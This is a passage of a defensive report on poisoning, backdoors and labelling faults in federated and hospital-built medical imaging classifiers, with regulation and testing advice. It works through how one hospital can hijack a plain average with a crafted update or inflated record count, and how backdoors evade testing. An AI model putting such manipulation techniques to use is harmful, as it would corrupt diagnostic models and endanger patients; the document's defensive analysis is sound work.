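Abtahi and colleagues consider a fault extremely difficult to trace in a federated network of 20 to 50 institutions. Tracing is more manageable with five hospitals, because the project can repeat the training five times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and see which omission improves the model. The result shows whose records change the model most, but an honest hospital with unusual patients could also stand out.

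### The weight of one hospital

The standard way to combine the hospitals' models is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. With K hospitals, the server calculates

new shared model = (n₁/n) × w₁ + … + (n_K/n) × w_K

where w₁ is the model that hospital 1 sends back, n₁ is its number of records, and n is the total number of records. One of five equal hospitals has 20% of the weight, and one of fifty has 2%.

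If each hospital takes one training step on all its records before reporting back, this average is identical to the step the server would have taken with pooled records, so a mislabelled X-ray has the same effect either way. In practice, hospitals take many steps between rounds to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate. Federated learning mainly makes an honest hospital's bad records harder to see, and does not inherently give them more influence.

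A hospital that breaks the rules can affect the shared model much more, because the formula uses both numbers it sends without checking them. Suppose each of the five hospitals has 120 records, but one reports 1,200. Its weight rises from 20% to 71%. An extra zero typed by accident would have the same effect. The project can prevent this by capping the number of records any hospital may claim, or by giving every hospital equal weight. With equal weights, though, a clinic with 20 patients would count as much as a hospital with 2,000.

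A contributor can do even more by falsifying the model itself. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that a single participant can make a plain average take any value it chooses. Suppose four honest hospitals send changes of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 to one of the model's internal numbers. A fifth can make the average change −3 by sending 5 × (−3) − 4.3 = −19.3, where 4.3 is the sum of the other changes. It must know that sum to hit −3 exactly, but it could ruin the model without it.

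Bad records usually can't alter a shared model as freely as falsified model changes can. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out that a participant who trains normally on false data can send only changes that some set of data could produce, whereas a falsified change can be anything. A software bug at an honest hospital could also send the server changes that are just as wrong as falsified ones.

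### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of a few bad sites. One such rule, the median, takes the middle value for each of the model's internal numbers. Another, the trimmed mean, drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values for each number and averages the rest.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one hospital's entire update, meaning all the changes it sends. The project first decides how many bad hospitals, f, it wants to withstand. Computer scientists call participants that may behave arbitrarily "Byzantine". For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 most similar updates from the other hospitals, where n here is the number of hospitals. It then uses the update with the smallest total.

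The table applies these rules to the five hospitals above. In one case, the fifth hospital sends the false value −19.3. In the other, it is an honest children's hospital that sends a change of 5, which is correct for its patients.

| | Fifth hospital falsifies (−19.3) | Fifth hospital is honest (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the honest hospitals | 1.08 | 1.86 |
| Plain average | −3.00 | 1.86 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.10 |
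| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.97 | 1.17 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three rules work well against the false value, but they also give almost no weight to the children's hospital. Only the plain average gives the right result in the honest case.

Krum's original guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 hospitals to withstand f bad ones, so a project needs five hospitals to withstand one bad one and seven to withstand two. The guarantee does not cover a project with four hospitals, one of them bad, because its formula then divides by zero. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a guarantee for a slightly changed version of Krum whenever fewer than half the participants are bad, so four hospitals could use that version to withstand one bad one.

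The guarantee for four hospitals is weak, though. It allows the chosen update to be up to 2.2 times as far from the honest hospitals' average as the two most different honest hospitals are from each other. The median can still be used, but with four values it is the average of the middle two, which is the same as a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest values.

### When the unusual hospital is honest

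The early guarantees for these rules assume that honest participants have similar data. Under that assumption, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that the trimmed mean's error is, up to constants and logarithms, about

α/√r + 1/√(rm)

where α is the share of bad sites, r is the number of records per site, and m is the number of sites. For five hospitals with 120 records each, one of them bad, the two terms are 0.018 and 0.041. The bad hospital would then add less error than ordinary chance does, and both terms shrink as the hospitals collect more records.

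Robust aggregation rules can be much less accurate when the sites' data differ. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, divided images of handwritten digits unevenly among 20 participants, with some digits much rarer than others. With no attacker, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90% and the median 80.36%. The models trained with the robust rules had mostly learned the two or three most common digits. In a hospital project, the equivalent would be a classifier that never learned to recognise a disease seen mainly at one specialist centre.

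An attacker can exploit this without sending updates that look false. In another test, five of 25 participants copied one honest participant's updates. Accuracy was 92.73% with plain averaging, 64.27% with the median and 37.33% with Krum. The server could not filter out the copies because they were genuine updates, but they gave one participant's data far too much influence.

One of several proposed repairs, from Karimireddy and colleagues, is to put the updates into random groups, average each group, and apply the robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the original updates. This method needs enough participants. If four hospitals are grouped in pairs and one sends a bad update, the server has only two averages and can't identify which one contains it.

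The method in *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces each update with the average of n − f updates, made up of itself and its nearest neighbours, before applying a rule such as the median. In the table's example, this gives 1.08 in both cases, which is correct when the fifth hospital is lying but still leaves out the children's hospital.

A gentler approach limits how much any one update can change the model, rather than rejecting the update. Centred clipping, one such rule, kept 98.78% accuracy on the uneven digit data and 91.53% when participants copied each other. It preserves some influence for a hospital with unusual records, but also for one that sends bad updates.

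No rule for combining hospitals' values can completely avoid error from a bad one. Suppose four hospitals send 0, 5, 5 and 10, and one of these values may be bad. If the 10 is bad, the average of the other three is 3.3. If the 0 is bad, it is 6.7. The server receives the same four numbers in both cases, so any single estimate will be off by at least about 1.7 in one of them.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, used an argument of this kind to prove a minimum error that applies to every rule. If f of n hospitals are bad, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

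(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The error is how far the honest hospitals' average loss is above its minimum. G describes how much their updates can differ even when the shared model minimizes that loss. B describes how much more they can differ as the model moves away from that point, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises. No guarantee is possible if the share of bad hospitals reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B is zero and falls as B grows.

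The table gives the middle part of the formula, f/(n − (2 + B²)f), for one bad hospital.

| Hospitals | B² = 0 | B² = 1 | B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | No guarantee possible |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.022 |

If hospitals differ by the same amount in both cases, one bad hospital among four raises the minimum error at least 24 times as much as one among fifty. Adding more patients per hospital would not remove this error, because it comes from real differences between hospitals rather than from chance. The formula is hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure how much the honest hospitals differ without knowing which ones are honest.

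### Federated experiments with medical data

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to a small hospital project. Four centres with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients together trained a model that turns an MRI scan of the head into an artificial CT scan for planning radiotherapy. The researchers poisoned one centre at a time by mixing random noise into its scans, at strengths of 10%, 50% and 100%, and the centre then trained on them as usual.

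With plain averaging, strong noise at one centre made the shared model useless. Using the median instead restored performance almost to normal in most cases, but some combinations of centres remained significantly worse. At low noise, the median helped less consistently. Raggio and colleagues suggest that weak noise may look like an ordinary difference between centres, which had different scanners and settings.

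This is good evidence that bad data at one of four centres can ruin a model even if the centre follows the training procedure. However, the strongest noise is an extreme test because it replaces scans entirely, which would be obvious to anyone at the centre who opened one. The model also produces images rather than diagnoses, so the results don't show how many patients a classifier would miss.

*Minimal data poisoning attack in federated learning for medical image classification* (2025) tested an attack on classifiers using chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, lymph-node slides from Camelyon17 and skin photographs from HAM10000. The attack alters the parts of an image that matter most to the classifier and limits the changes to avoid detection. The study reports "44.49% less test accuracy" with 24% of the distortion budget, "compared to the other attacks". The figure appears to compare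 the new attack with older ones rather than measure a 44-point drop from a clean model. It is evidence that a more selective attack can do more damage, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how much accuracy it would lose.

Backdoors can also spread through federated training. *Secure yet fragile* tested this on small medical images. In models trained with plain averaging, backdoors worked on up to 99.93% of triggered tissue images in one collection and 100% in another. FedPer, a method that keeps part of the model separate at each site, reduced the success rate to zero on images of organs but remained highly vulnerable on one of the tissue collections. A defence that works on one type of image may therefore fail on another.

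The way researchers create simulated hospitals also affects the results. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (2022) tested a defence by dividing 191,456 CheXpert X-rays equally among the participants. The X-rays all came from Stanford, so every simulated hospital had the same kind of patients, equipment and labels, which makes a bad participant easier to recognise. The study also tested an uneven division of the 10,015 skin photographs in HAM10000. This is closer to real hospitals, but dividing one collection cannot reproduce all the differences between hospitals that collected their data separately.

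### Do reassuring results from large systems apply to a few hospitals?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that researchers have exaggerated the danger of poisoning to federated systems in commercial use. Published attacks often assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. In a test with plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures, poisoned data from 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy only from 86.6% to 85.1%.

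They also simulated federated learning between organisations such as banks and hospitals, and found that data poisoning had no effect even with plain averaging. They did not test falsified updates in this setting, considering such attacks impractical because organisations sign contracts, maintain their software professionally, and could face criminal charges.

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations and found that the many honest ones outweighed the bad ones, even when all the poisoned data was in a few organisations. That finding doesn't apply to a handful of hospitals. One of four equal hospitals has 25% of the weight, and in an experiment by Raggio and colleagues, noisy data at one of four centres was enough to break the model.

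Their tests also measured overall accuracy, which can hide errors in one group of patients. They did not test targeted attacks or backdoors, but they note that earlier researchers had planted backdoors with simple label changes despite leading defences.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, also found that idealised experiments often overstate the risk. In the systems they studied, the server picks a few of many devices at random for each round. If it picks ten of 100, an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four bad devices into any given round. Hospital projects usually lack this protection because all the hospitals take part in every round, as the four centres did.

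The argument about contracts applies better to hospitals, because a partner hospital would have much to lose if caught sabotaging the model. But a contract doesn't prevent accidental errors, such as labelling software missing pneumonia. In a small consortium, an honest hospital with bad records is more likely than sabotage, and its records affect the model far more than one contributor's would in the systems that Shejwalkar and colleagues studied.

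Some of their practical advice applies at any scale. They found that limiting how much data each participant can contribute was a highly effective defence against data poisoning. In their CIFAR-10 tests without an attack, limiting the size of each update also did not reduce accuracy, whereas the Krum defence reduced it from 86.6% to 46.9%. These limits are a sensible starting point for hospitals that need to keep an unusual partner.

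### What secure aggregation hides

The server has to see each hospital's update to apply the median or Krum, but hospitals may have good reason to hide their updates. Raggio and colleagues tested whether a curious server operator could tell if a particular patient's scans had been in a centre's training data. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. These figures show the worst case, because the attacker already had the scans. Still, learning that a patient's scans were in the training data could reveal that the patient was treated for a brain disease.

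Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update with random numbers. In a simple version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The server receives only scrambled updates, but the secret numbers cancel out when it adds the updates together. In the experiment, this reduced the area under the curve to between 0.23 and 0.56, with no loss of image quality.

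Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, so it can't calculate their median, measure the distances that Krum needs, or detect that one hospital's update is a hundred times larger than the others. Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation against the privacy attack and the median against poisoning, in separate experiments. Combining the two protections requires additional cryptography.

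Many projects probably use neither secure aggregation nor a defence such as Krum. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, of which seven offer secure aggregation and three offer Krum or a similar defence. Two platforms offer both, though the list doesn't show whether the features work together.

Leaving out one hospital at a time still works under secure aggregation, because the server needs only the finished models. The hospitals can also check the size of their own updates before masking them. This would catch an oversized update caused by a software bug, but it wouldn't stop a hospital that lies about the check.

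### What privacy law permits

Abtahi and colleagues argue that laws protecting patients' privacy, such as HIPAA in the US and the GDPR in the EU, also make poisoning harder to detect, because finding a pattern requires comparing many patients' records. They call this the "privacy regulation paradox". They report that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

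Their legal analysis is milder than that phrase suggests. They accept that both laws allow processing for purposes such as health-care operations and security, and call the difficulties "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". Institutions would have to write monitoring procedures and document their reasons.

The law also requires some checking. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data, and to protect those data from improper alteration. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Its restrictions on automated decisions, which Abtahi and colleagues cite as an obstacle, apply to decisions that significantly affect a person. Flagging an X-ray for a second reading before it goes into a training set would seldom have that effect.

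A hospital therefore has considerable freedom to check its own records. Comparing identifiable records between hospitals is harder, but often unnecessary. Under HIPAA, hospitals can share a "limited data set", which omits names and most other direct identifiers, for research or health-care operations if the recipient signs a data use agreement. This data would be enough to find duplicates or compare how hospitals label their records.

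### The European Health Data Space

The EU is building a system that will make such arrangements common. Regulation 2025/327, which came into force in March 2025, created the European Health Data Space. It allows secondary use of health data, meaning research and other uses beyond a patient's own care, for purposes that include training and testing algorithms for medical devices. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, so the system has not yet produced evidence about poisoned classifiers.

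The system does not rely on federated learning, although it is often described as "federated". A developer will apply for a permit from a national health data access body, which will obtain the records from hospitals and other holders and provide them in a secure processing environment. This is a closed computer system where the developer can work with the data but can take out only non-personal results. The federated part is HealthData@EU, a network that connects the national bodies so that a developer can request data from several countries.

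Federated learning would be compatible with the regulation. According to its preamble, bringing questions to the data is preferable to moving the data, where possible. But the regulation also allows the European Commission to host a secure environment with records from more than one country, so the basic design is closer to pooling under strict access controls.

This helps developers find contamination, because inside the environment they can compare hospitals and screen individual records. Datasets collected with public funding must also have a label describing their quality and usefulness. But the label covers the whole dataset, so it could be accurate and still not show that one hospital's software had missed 32 cases of pneumonia.

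Whether anyone can trace a suspicious record depends on the form in which the developer receives it. By default, the developer receives anonymised data, which nobody should be able to link back to a patient's chart. If the developer shows that anonymised data would not be enough, the access body can provide pseudonymised records, with codes in place of identities. The developer may not try to identify the patients, but the access body or a trusted third party keeps the key and could use it to ask the hospital to check a chart.

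## Testing, deploying and updating a classifier whose training data may be contaminated

Developers judge a finished classifier mainly by its score on a test set, because they can't check it directly the way a hospital can check a doubtful record against the patient's chart. The score can be good even when the training data contain many bad records.

### Why a contaminated classifier can pass its test

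Test records usually come from the same hospitals as the training records and have the same faults. In the invented five-hospital study, labelling software at the fifth hospital missed 32 of 40 pneumonia cases. Suppose each hospital also supplies 120 test patients, 40 of them with pneumonia, and the software again misses 32 of the 40 cases at the fifth. A classifier that has learned to recognise the fifth hospital misses all 40 cases there and finds 36 of 40 at each of the others. Its true sensitivity is 144 of 200, or 72%. But only 168 of the 200 cases are labelled as pneumonia, so the developer measures a sensitivity of 144 of 168, or 86%.

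Breaking the results down by hospital would still expose the fault. The fifth hospital would have eight labelled cases, compared with 40 at each of the others, and the classifier would have found none of the eight. Accuracy would not help, because if the classifier correctly clears the 80 healthy patients there, the faulty labels raise its apparent accuracy from 67% to 93%.

A backdoor doesn't change a classifier's test score unless some test images contain the trigger, so testing Tamang's poisoned classifier on a million more X-rays without the trigger would not have exposed the backdoor.

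Even when the labels are right and there is no trigger, some patient groups in the test data may be too small to measure the classifier's accuracy precisely. If a classifier detects 16 of 20 diseased patients in one group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval (the range of true values that fit the result reasonably well) is about 58% to 92% by Wilson's method. The classifier might work as well in this group as elsewhere, or it might miss two in five diseased patients.

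### How many patients it takes to notice a fall

To notice that sensitivity has fallen from p₀ to p₁, a tester needs about

n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

patients with the disease. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, called the power, of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is about 86. If 2% of the people tested have the disease, finding 86 of them means testing 4,300 people.

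| Fall in sensitivity | Diseased patients needed | People tested if 10% have the disease | People tested if 2% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 316 | 3,160 | 15,800 |
| 90% to 80% | 86 | 860 | 4,300 |
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 240 | 1,200 |

These numbers apply to each group separately. If the group of interest is a tenth of all patients, the test needs 43,000 patients instead of 4,300. The formula assumes the tester already knows the sensitivity should be 90%. Comparing sensitivities measured at two hospitals, for example, takes about 199 diseased patients at each.

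The typical clinical prediction study has about 100 positive cases, so running the 86-patient test once would leave only about 14 for training.

### What external validation adds

External validation means testing a classifier on patients from a source whose data was not used to build it. It can expose site signatures and labelling faults that the training and test sets share. When Zech and colleagues tested their classifier this way, it performed much worse on patients in Indiana than on new patients from the two original hospitals.

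The outside source has to be independent of the training data in both its images and its labelling method. A merged public dataset may contain some of the training images, and separate hospitals can use the same labelling method. If the program that labels both the Boston and the Stanford X-rays misreads a phrase in one collection, it will probably misread it in the other.

An outside hospital may also have few patients of the kind a poisoned classifier fails on, as Kulkarni and colleagues found with patients under 20. External tests often include too few patients with the disease to measure sensitivity precisely. Indiana had 39 pneumonia patients, and if a classifier had detected 35 of them, its true sensitivity could have been from 76% to 96%. An external test is also no better than an internal one at finding a backdoor whose trigger nobody knows.

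A classifier that performs poorly on another hospital's data isn't ready for use there, but the reason can be hard to determine. The poor result might come from bad training records, or from a different scanner and sicker patients.

### Before training

Bad records are easiest to deal with before anyone trains a model on them. The main control at this stage is provenance. For each record, the developer should know which hospital and machine it came from and when, who labeled it and on what evidence, and which files and programs it has passed through since. Gibson and colleagues, who traced the stroke and diabetes tables, recommend that journals and data repositories make provenance reporting mandatory. They also say that models built solely on unreliable data should never directly inform decisions about patients.

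The evidence for this control is strong where a whole dataset has no known origin, because asking a few questions would have prevented 125 studies from using those two tables. The evidence is much weaker for insider attacks, because an image altered by a technician still comes with a clean record of its origin.

Checking a random sample of records against the charts makes the paperwork more trustworthy. If a hospital sends 200 records and ten are false, a doctor who checks 51 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per record, the check takes a little over four hours. If only two are false, the chance is about 45%, so a clean sample makes widespread errors unlikely but can easily miss a few. The screening methods described earlier can help identify further records to check.

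### Testing before first use

The test set should have different patients and different labelers from the training set. Ideally, two doctors read each image independently and a third settles disagreements, or the label comes from a later confirmed diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner's comparison of public labels with the images is good evidence that labels extracted from reports are not accurate enough for a test set. The main burden is doctors' time. Two five-minute readings for each of 600 patients add up to 100 hours.

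Developers can use the same images to look for crude triggers by covering one part of an image at a time and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. This could catch a white square in a corner, but it would probably miss a faint pattern spread across two days of intensive-care measurements, like the one Joe and colleagues used.

A third check is to retrain the classifier several times, leaving out a different hospital each time, and test every version on the same independent patients. If the classifier performs better without one hospital's records, those records are worth inspecting. The developer can also test each version on the hospital left out of its training data. Howard and colleagues showed the value of using different hospitals for training and testing in their work on pathology slides.

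Retraining on a small dataset takes little computing time, but the results are noisy. Suppose the full classifier finds 84 of 100 diseased patients and the version trained without hospital D finds 91, detecting nine that the full classifier missed but missing two that it found. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the probability of seeing at least one is higher across several comparisons. Leaving out a hospital also shrinks the training set, which can mask an improvement. The check cannot detect a fault that every hospital shares. Like any other test on ordinary patients, it will also miss a backdoor, because their data don't contain the trigger.

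In a silent trial, the hospital runs the classifier on current patients, using its own machines and software, and compares the classifier's answers with the eventual diagnoses. The doctors don't see the answers, so no patient's care depends on them. None of the poisoning experiments described earlier included a silent trial, so the case for one here rests on reasoning. The trial also takes time, because a clinic that sees 50 eligible patients a week, 2% of them with the disease, needs 86 weeks to collect 86 cases.

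A silent trial can also overstate the classifier's sensitivity, because doctors miss some cases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and doctors recognise 80. The classifier finds 76 of those 80, plus ten of the 20 the doctors missed. If nobody investigates further, its sensitivity appears to be 95% (76 of 80), when it is 86% (86 of 100). The hospital could give extra tests to some of the patients whom both the doctors and the classifier cleared. But only ten of these more than 800 patients have the disease, so a random sample of 100 would include about one case.

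### Monitoring, updates and rollback

Once a classifier is in use, the hospital should keep comparing its predictions with confirmed diagnoses, separately for each important group of patients. The best argument for this is Kulkarni and colleagues' experiment, in which only a breakdown by group exposed the missed pneumonia in under-20s. But if a group has two confirmed cases a month, collecting 86 takes 43 months. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a backdoored system would go unnoticed for less time than that, 6 to 24 months after passing its initial tests.

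A hospital can catch large failures sooner with a simple rule, such as suspending the classifier for a group if it misses six or more of 20 confirmed cases. This rule would suspend a classifier with 90% sensitivity by chance about 1% of the time, and would catch one whose sensitivity has fallen to 60% in 87% of cases. A hospital that watches 20 groups will get at least one false alarm in about a fifth of its rounds of checks, so it needs staff with time to investigate.

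The training records added in an update may bring new contamination, so the developer should compare the old and new classifiers patient by patient as well as by total score. Both versions might find 108 of 120 cases, for example, while the new one finds six that the old one missed and misses six that the old one found. The developer should examine the six newly missed cases. If four of them are dialysis patients, that is a warning that the update may have made the classifier worse for that group.

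Local adaptation needs the same review even when it seems minor. Suppose a hospital has 20 local patients with the disease and sets the cut-off at the third-lowest score, to catch 18 of them. If two healthy people with very low scores are also labelled "disease" in the local data, the hospital must lower the cut-off to the lowest score of any real patient to catch 90% of the apparent cases, and false alarms will rise.

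Developers should keep a fixed copy of the dataset, the training code and the classifier for every version. They can then find out when a bad record entered, retrain without it, and use an earlier version in the meantime. Storing data on a few hundred patients is cheap, although privacy rules may limit how long a hospital can keep the records. The copies must go back to before the contamination. If a developer retrains every month and discovers contamination 14 months after it entered the dataset, all 14 versions trained since then are suspect.

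Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help patients whom the faulty version has already cleared. Suppose the faulty version screened 5,000 people, 2% of whom had the disease, with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It would have missed 20 patients, who would be among about 4,675 people with negative results. Running the restored version on their stored images would be a quick way to choose whom to recheck first.

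### Disagreement between models

Abtahi and colleagues propose another form of monitoring, MEDLEY (Medical Ensemble Diagnostic system with Leveraged Diversity), which two of them helped to develop. A hospital would run several different models on each patient and keep their disagreements visible instead of merging the answers. The hospital would first measure how often the models normally disagree, then look for changes, such as a sudden rise in one demographic group. To protect a pneumonia classifier, Abtahi and colleagues suggest comparing the current version with the previous two and with other companies' models. Radiologists would review cases where the current version differed from the older ones.

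They label all these configurations "unvalidated" and say that nobody has assessed their computing costs, number of alerts or false alarm rate. A rough calculation shows how slow detection could be. Suppose a hospital takes 70 X-rays a week from one group of patients, and the models normally disagree on 4% of them, or 2.8 a week. Seven of the 70 patients have pneumonia. If poisoning makes the classifier miss another 10% of those cases, and the other models catch them all, disagreements rise to 3.5 a week. Detecting that rise with 80% power would take about 48 weeks.

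Checking the classifier's predictions against confirmed diagnoses would take about 12 weeks to reach 86 cases, if doctors confirm every case. Looking for disagreement between models is more attractive where diagnoses come years later or never.

MEDLEY also depends on the models having independent faults. Abtahi and colleagues would treat a change as probably legitimate if different kinds of model agree with each other but differ from their older versions. But the same pattern would appear if all the new versions had been trained on the same contaminated archive.

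They also suggest using models whose outputs doctors can check against anatomy or medical rules. They cite Dynasmile, a program that turns video of a patient's smile into 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so an impossible face would stand out. This might suit measurement tasks, but it wouldn't expose a wrong diagnosis such as "no pneumonia", which is a possible answer for any chest X-ray.

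### American rules in December 2026

The FDA's most relevant document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is still a January 2025 draft. It is not yet meant to be implemented, and even the final version will contain only nonbinding recommendations (Federal Register, 2025). The agency also plans to draft separate guidance on generative AI, according to Taylor.

FDA reviewers already ask about poisoning. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, describes a "dramatic increase" in cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions on data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products that never connect to the internet. The firm sells advice on such submissions and sees only its own clients' cases, but it has little reason to invent the questions.

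In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act legally requires makers of connected devices to plan for security vulnerabilities, but it does not specify how to test training data. The FDA's general cybersecurity guidance is final and covers all kinds of device software.

The rules on planned changes are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future updates and how the company will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those updates without a new submission for each one. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, summarises the final guidance from August 2025 and stresses that companies must carry out the changes exactly as planned. It advises them to link each expected update to protocols for data, testing, cybersecurity and monitoring.

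When a classifier retrains on new patients, the tests in the plan may be the only safeguard against deploying a version trained on a contaminated batch of records. A plan that requires only unchanged overall accuracy would miss the attack on under-20s. A better plan would set a minimum sensitivity for each group, name the independent test set, and specify when the company must return to the previous version.

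### European rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" and tampering with pretrained components, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Abtahi and colleagues write, though, that the Act and the EU's Medical Device Regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing of AI devices.

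Article 15 of the EU AI Act directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but it does not prescribe a test, a pass mark, or a number of bad records that a classifier must withstand.

Other provisions cover accidental contamination. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that both adversarial and non-adversarial faults in training data can change a model's outputs. Article 10 of the Act, on data quality, requires developers to document where their data came from and to use datasets that are as free of errors as possible. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 requires safeguards against feedback loops, in which a classifier's biased outputs influence its later training. A hospital that stops ordering scans for patients whom the classifier clears could create such a loop.

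None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to 2 August 2028, citing late technical standards among other reasons. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027. The same dates apply to the minimum period for keeping logs.

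According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules will cover a device sold before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide where device law already gives equal or better protection, and can then limit the matching AI Act duties. It could limit those in Article 15, but not in a way that lowers overall protection.

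Device manufacturers lobbied to be regulated under medical device law alone. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they did not succeed, and most AI diagnostic devices will count as high-risk under the AI Act because they need an outside assessment. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 to revise the device rules could still give the industry much of what it wanted. Team-NB, which represents the bodies that carry out the assessments, warns that these bodies may need a new designation under the Act and that governments have wasted almost two years in setting up the procedure.

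Until 2028, the Medical Device Regulation is the main protection. It requires manufacturers to validate their software and consider information security, but it was written without poisoned training data in mind.

Since July 2026, a new article has allowed hospitals as well as developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, to detect bias in a high-risk system. This removes one obstacle to monitoring by group, but the article does not require hospitals to do it.

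### Models that hospitals build themselves

Device rules are written mainly for companies that sell products. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he thinks such models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

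In the EU, a hospital can make a device for its own patients without an outside assessment if no equivalent product on the market meets their needs. The device must still satisfy the general safety requirements, and the hospital may not transfer it to another legal entity. A classifier that several separate hospitals build and share might therefore not qualify for this exemption. A classifier that does qualify may also be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, because an AI device's high-risk status depends on whether an outside assessment is mandatory.

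Building a model in-house does not make it safer from poisoning, though Abtahi and colleagues say people commonly believe it does. The same insiders can reach the training data, the security team is usually smaller than a large company's, and the hospital often starts from somebody else's pretrained model. However, a hospital can check the training data against its own patient charts, an advantage they do not mention.

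### A decision about an 800-patient classifier

Suppose four hospitals each contribute 200 chest X-rays to a pneumonia classifier. Hospitals A, B and C each have 40 images labelled "pneumonia", and D has 15. The team trains the classifier on four fifths of the patients and tests it on the rest. It identifies 24 of the 27 test cases labelled "pneumonia", or 89%. The 95% interval is 72% to 96%, and only three of the 27 cases come from D. This result alone would not justify using the classifier on patients.

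The low count at D gives the team a reason to check the charts, and with 800 patients it can check every label in about 67 hours. It finds that D's software has recorded 25 pneumonia cases as healthy, corrects them, and retrains the classifier. A fifth hospital then supplies images from 600 adults, 120 of them with pneumonia, which two radiologists have labelled independently. The classifier finds 108 of the 120 cases, or 90%, with a confidence interval of 83% to 94%. Leaving any one of the four original hospitals out of the training data makes the classifier slightly worse, so no hospital's records appear to be harming it.

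The team next runs a 12-week silent trial at the four hospitals. The hospitals see 100 eligible adults a week in total, 10% of them with pneumonia, which gives 30 cases per hospital over the trial. The classifier finds 27 of the 30 at each. The interval for sensitivity at any single hospital is still 74% to 97%.

On this evidence, restricted use is reasonable. The classifier could serve as a second reader for adults at the four hospitals, where it could flag an X-ray but not remove one from the radiologist's list. If it misses a case, the radiologist still reads the X-ray, but may do so less carefully after coming to rely on the classifier. Children should be excluded because neither the outside test nor the silent trial included any.

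| Decision | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Wider use, including putting urgent X-rays first in the queue | At least 86 confirmed cases at each hospital with no sign of a fall from 90%; acceptable results in each important group; a tested way to restore the previous version |
| Restricted use as a second reader for adults | The results above, with monitoring against confirmed diagnoses from the first day |
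| Refusal | Records that nobody can trace, an unexplained improvement when one hospital is left out, or no means of confirming diagnoses after deployment |

At 2.5 cases a week, each hospital would need about 34 weeks to collect its 86 cases. Letting the classifier clear X-rays without a radiologist would require far stronger evidence than using it more widely, because every test in this example could miss a backdoor or a rare blind spot.

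If hospital D could not produce its charts, the team should drop all 200 of its records and repeat the outside test. A classifier trained on the other 600 patients might still be good enough for hospitals A, B and C. If its sensitivity fell well below 90%, the team should reject it and collect data from more patients, rather than put D's records back to raise its sensitivity.
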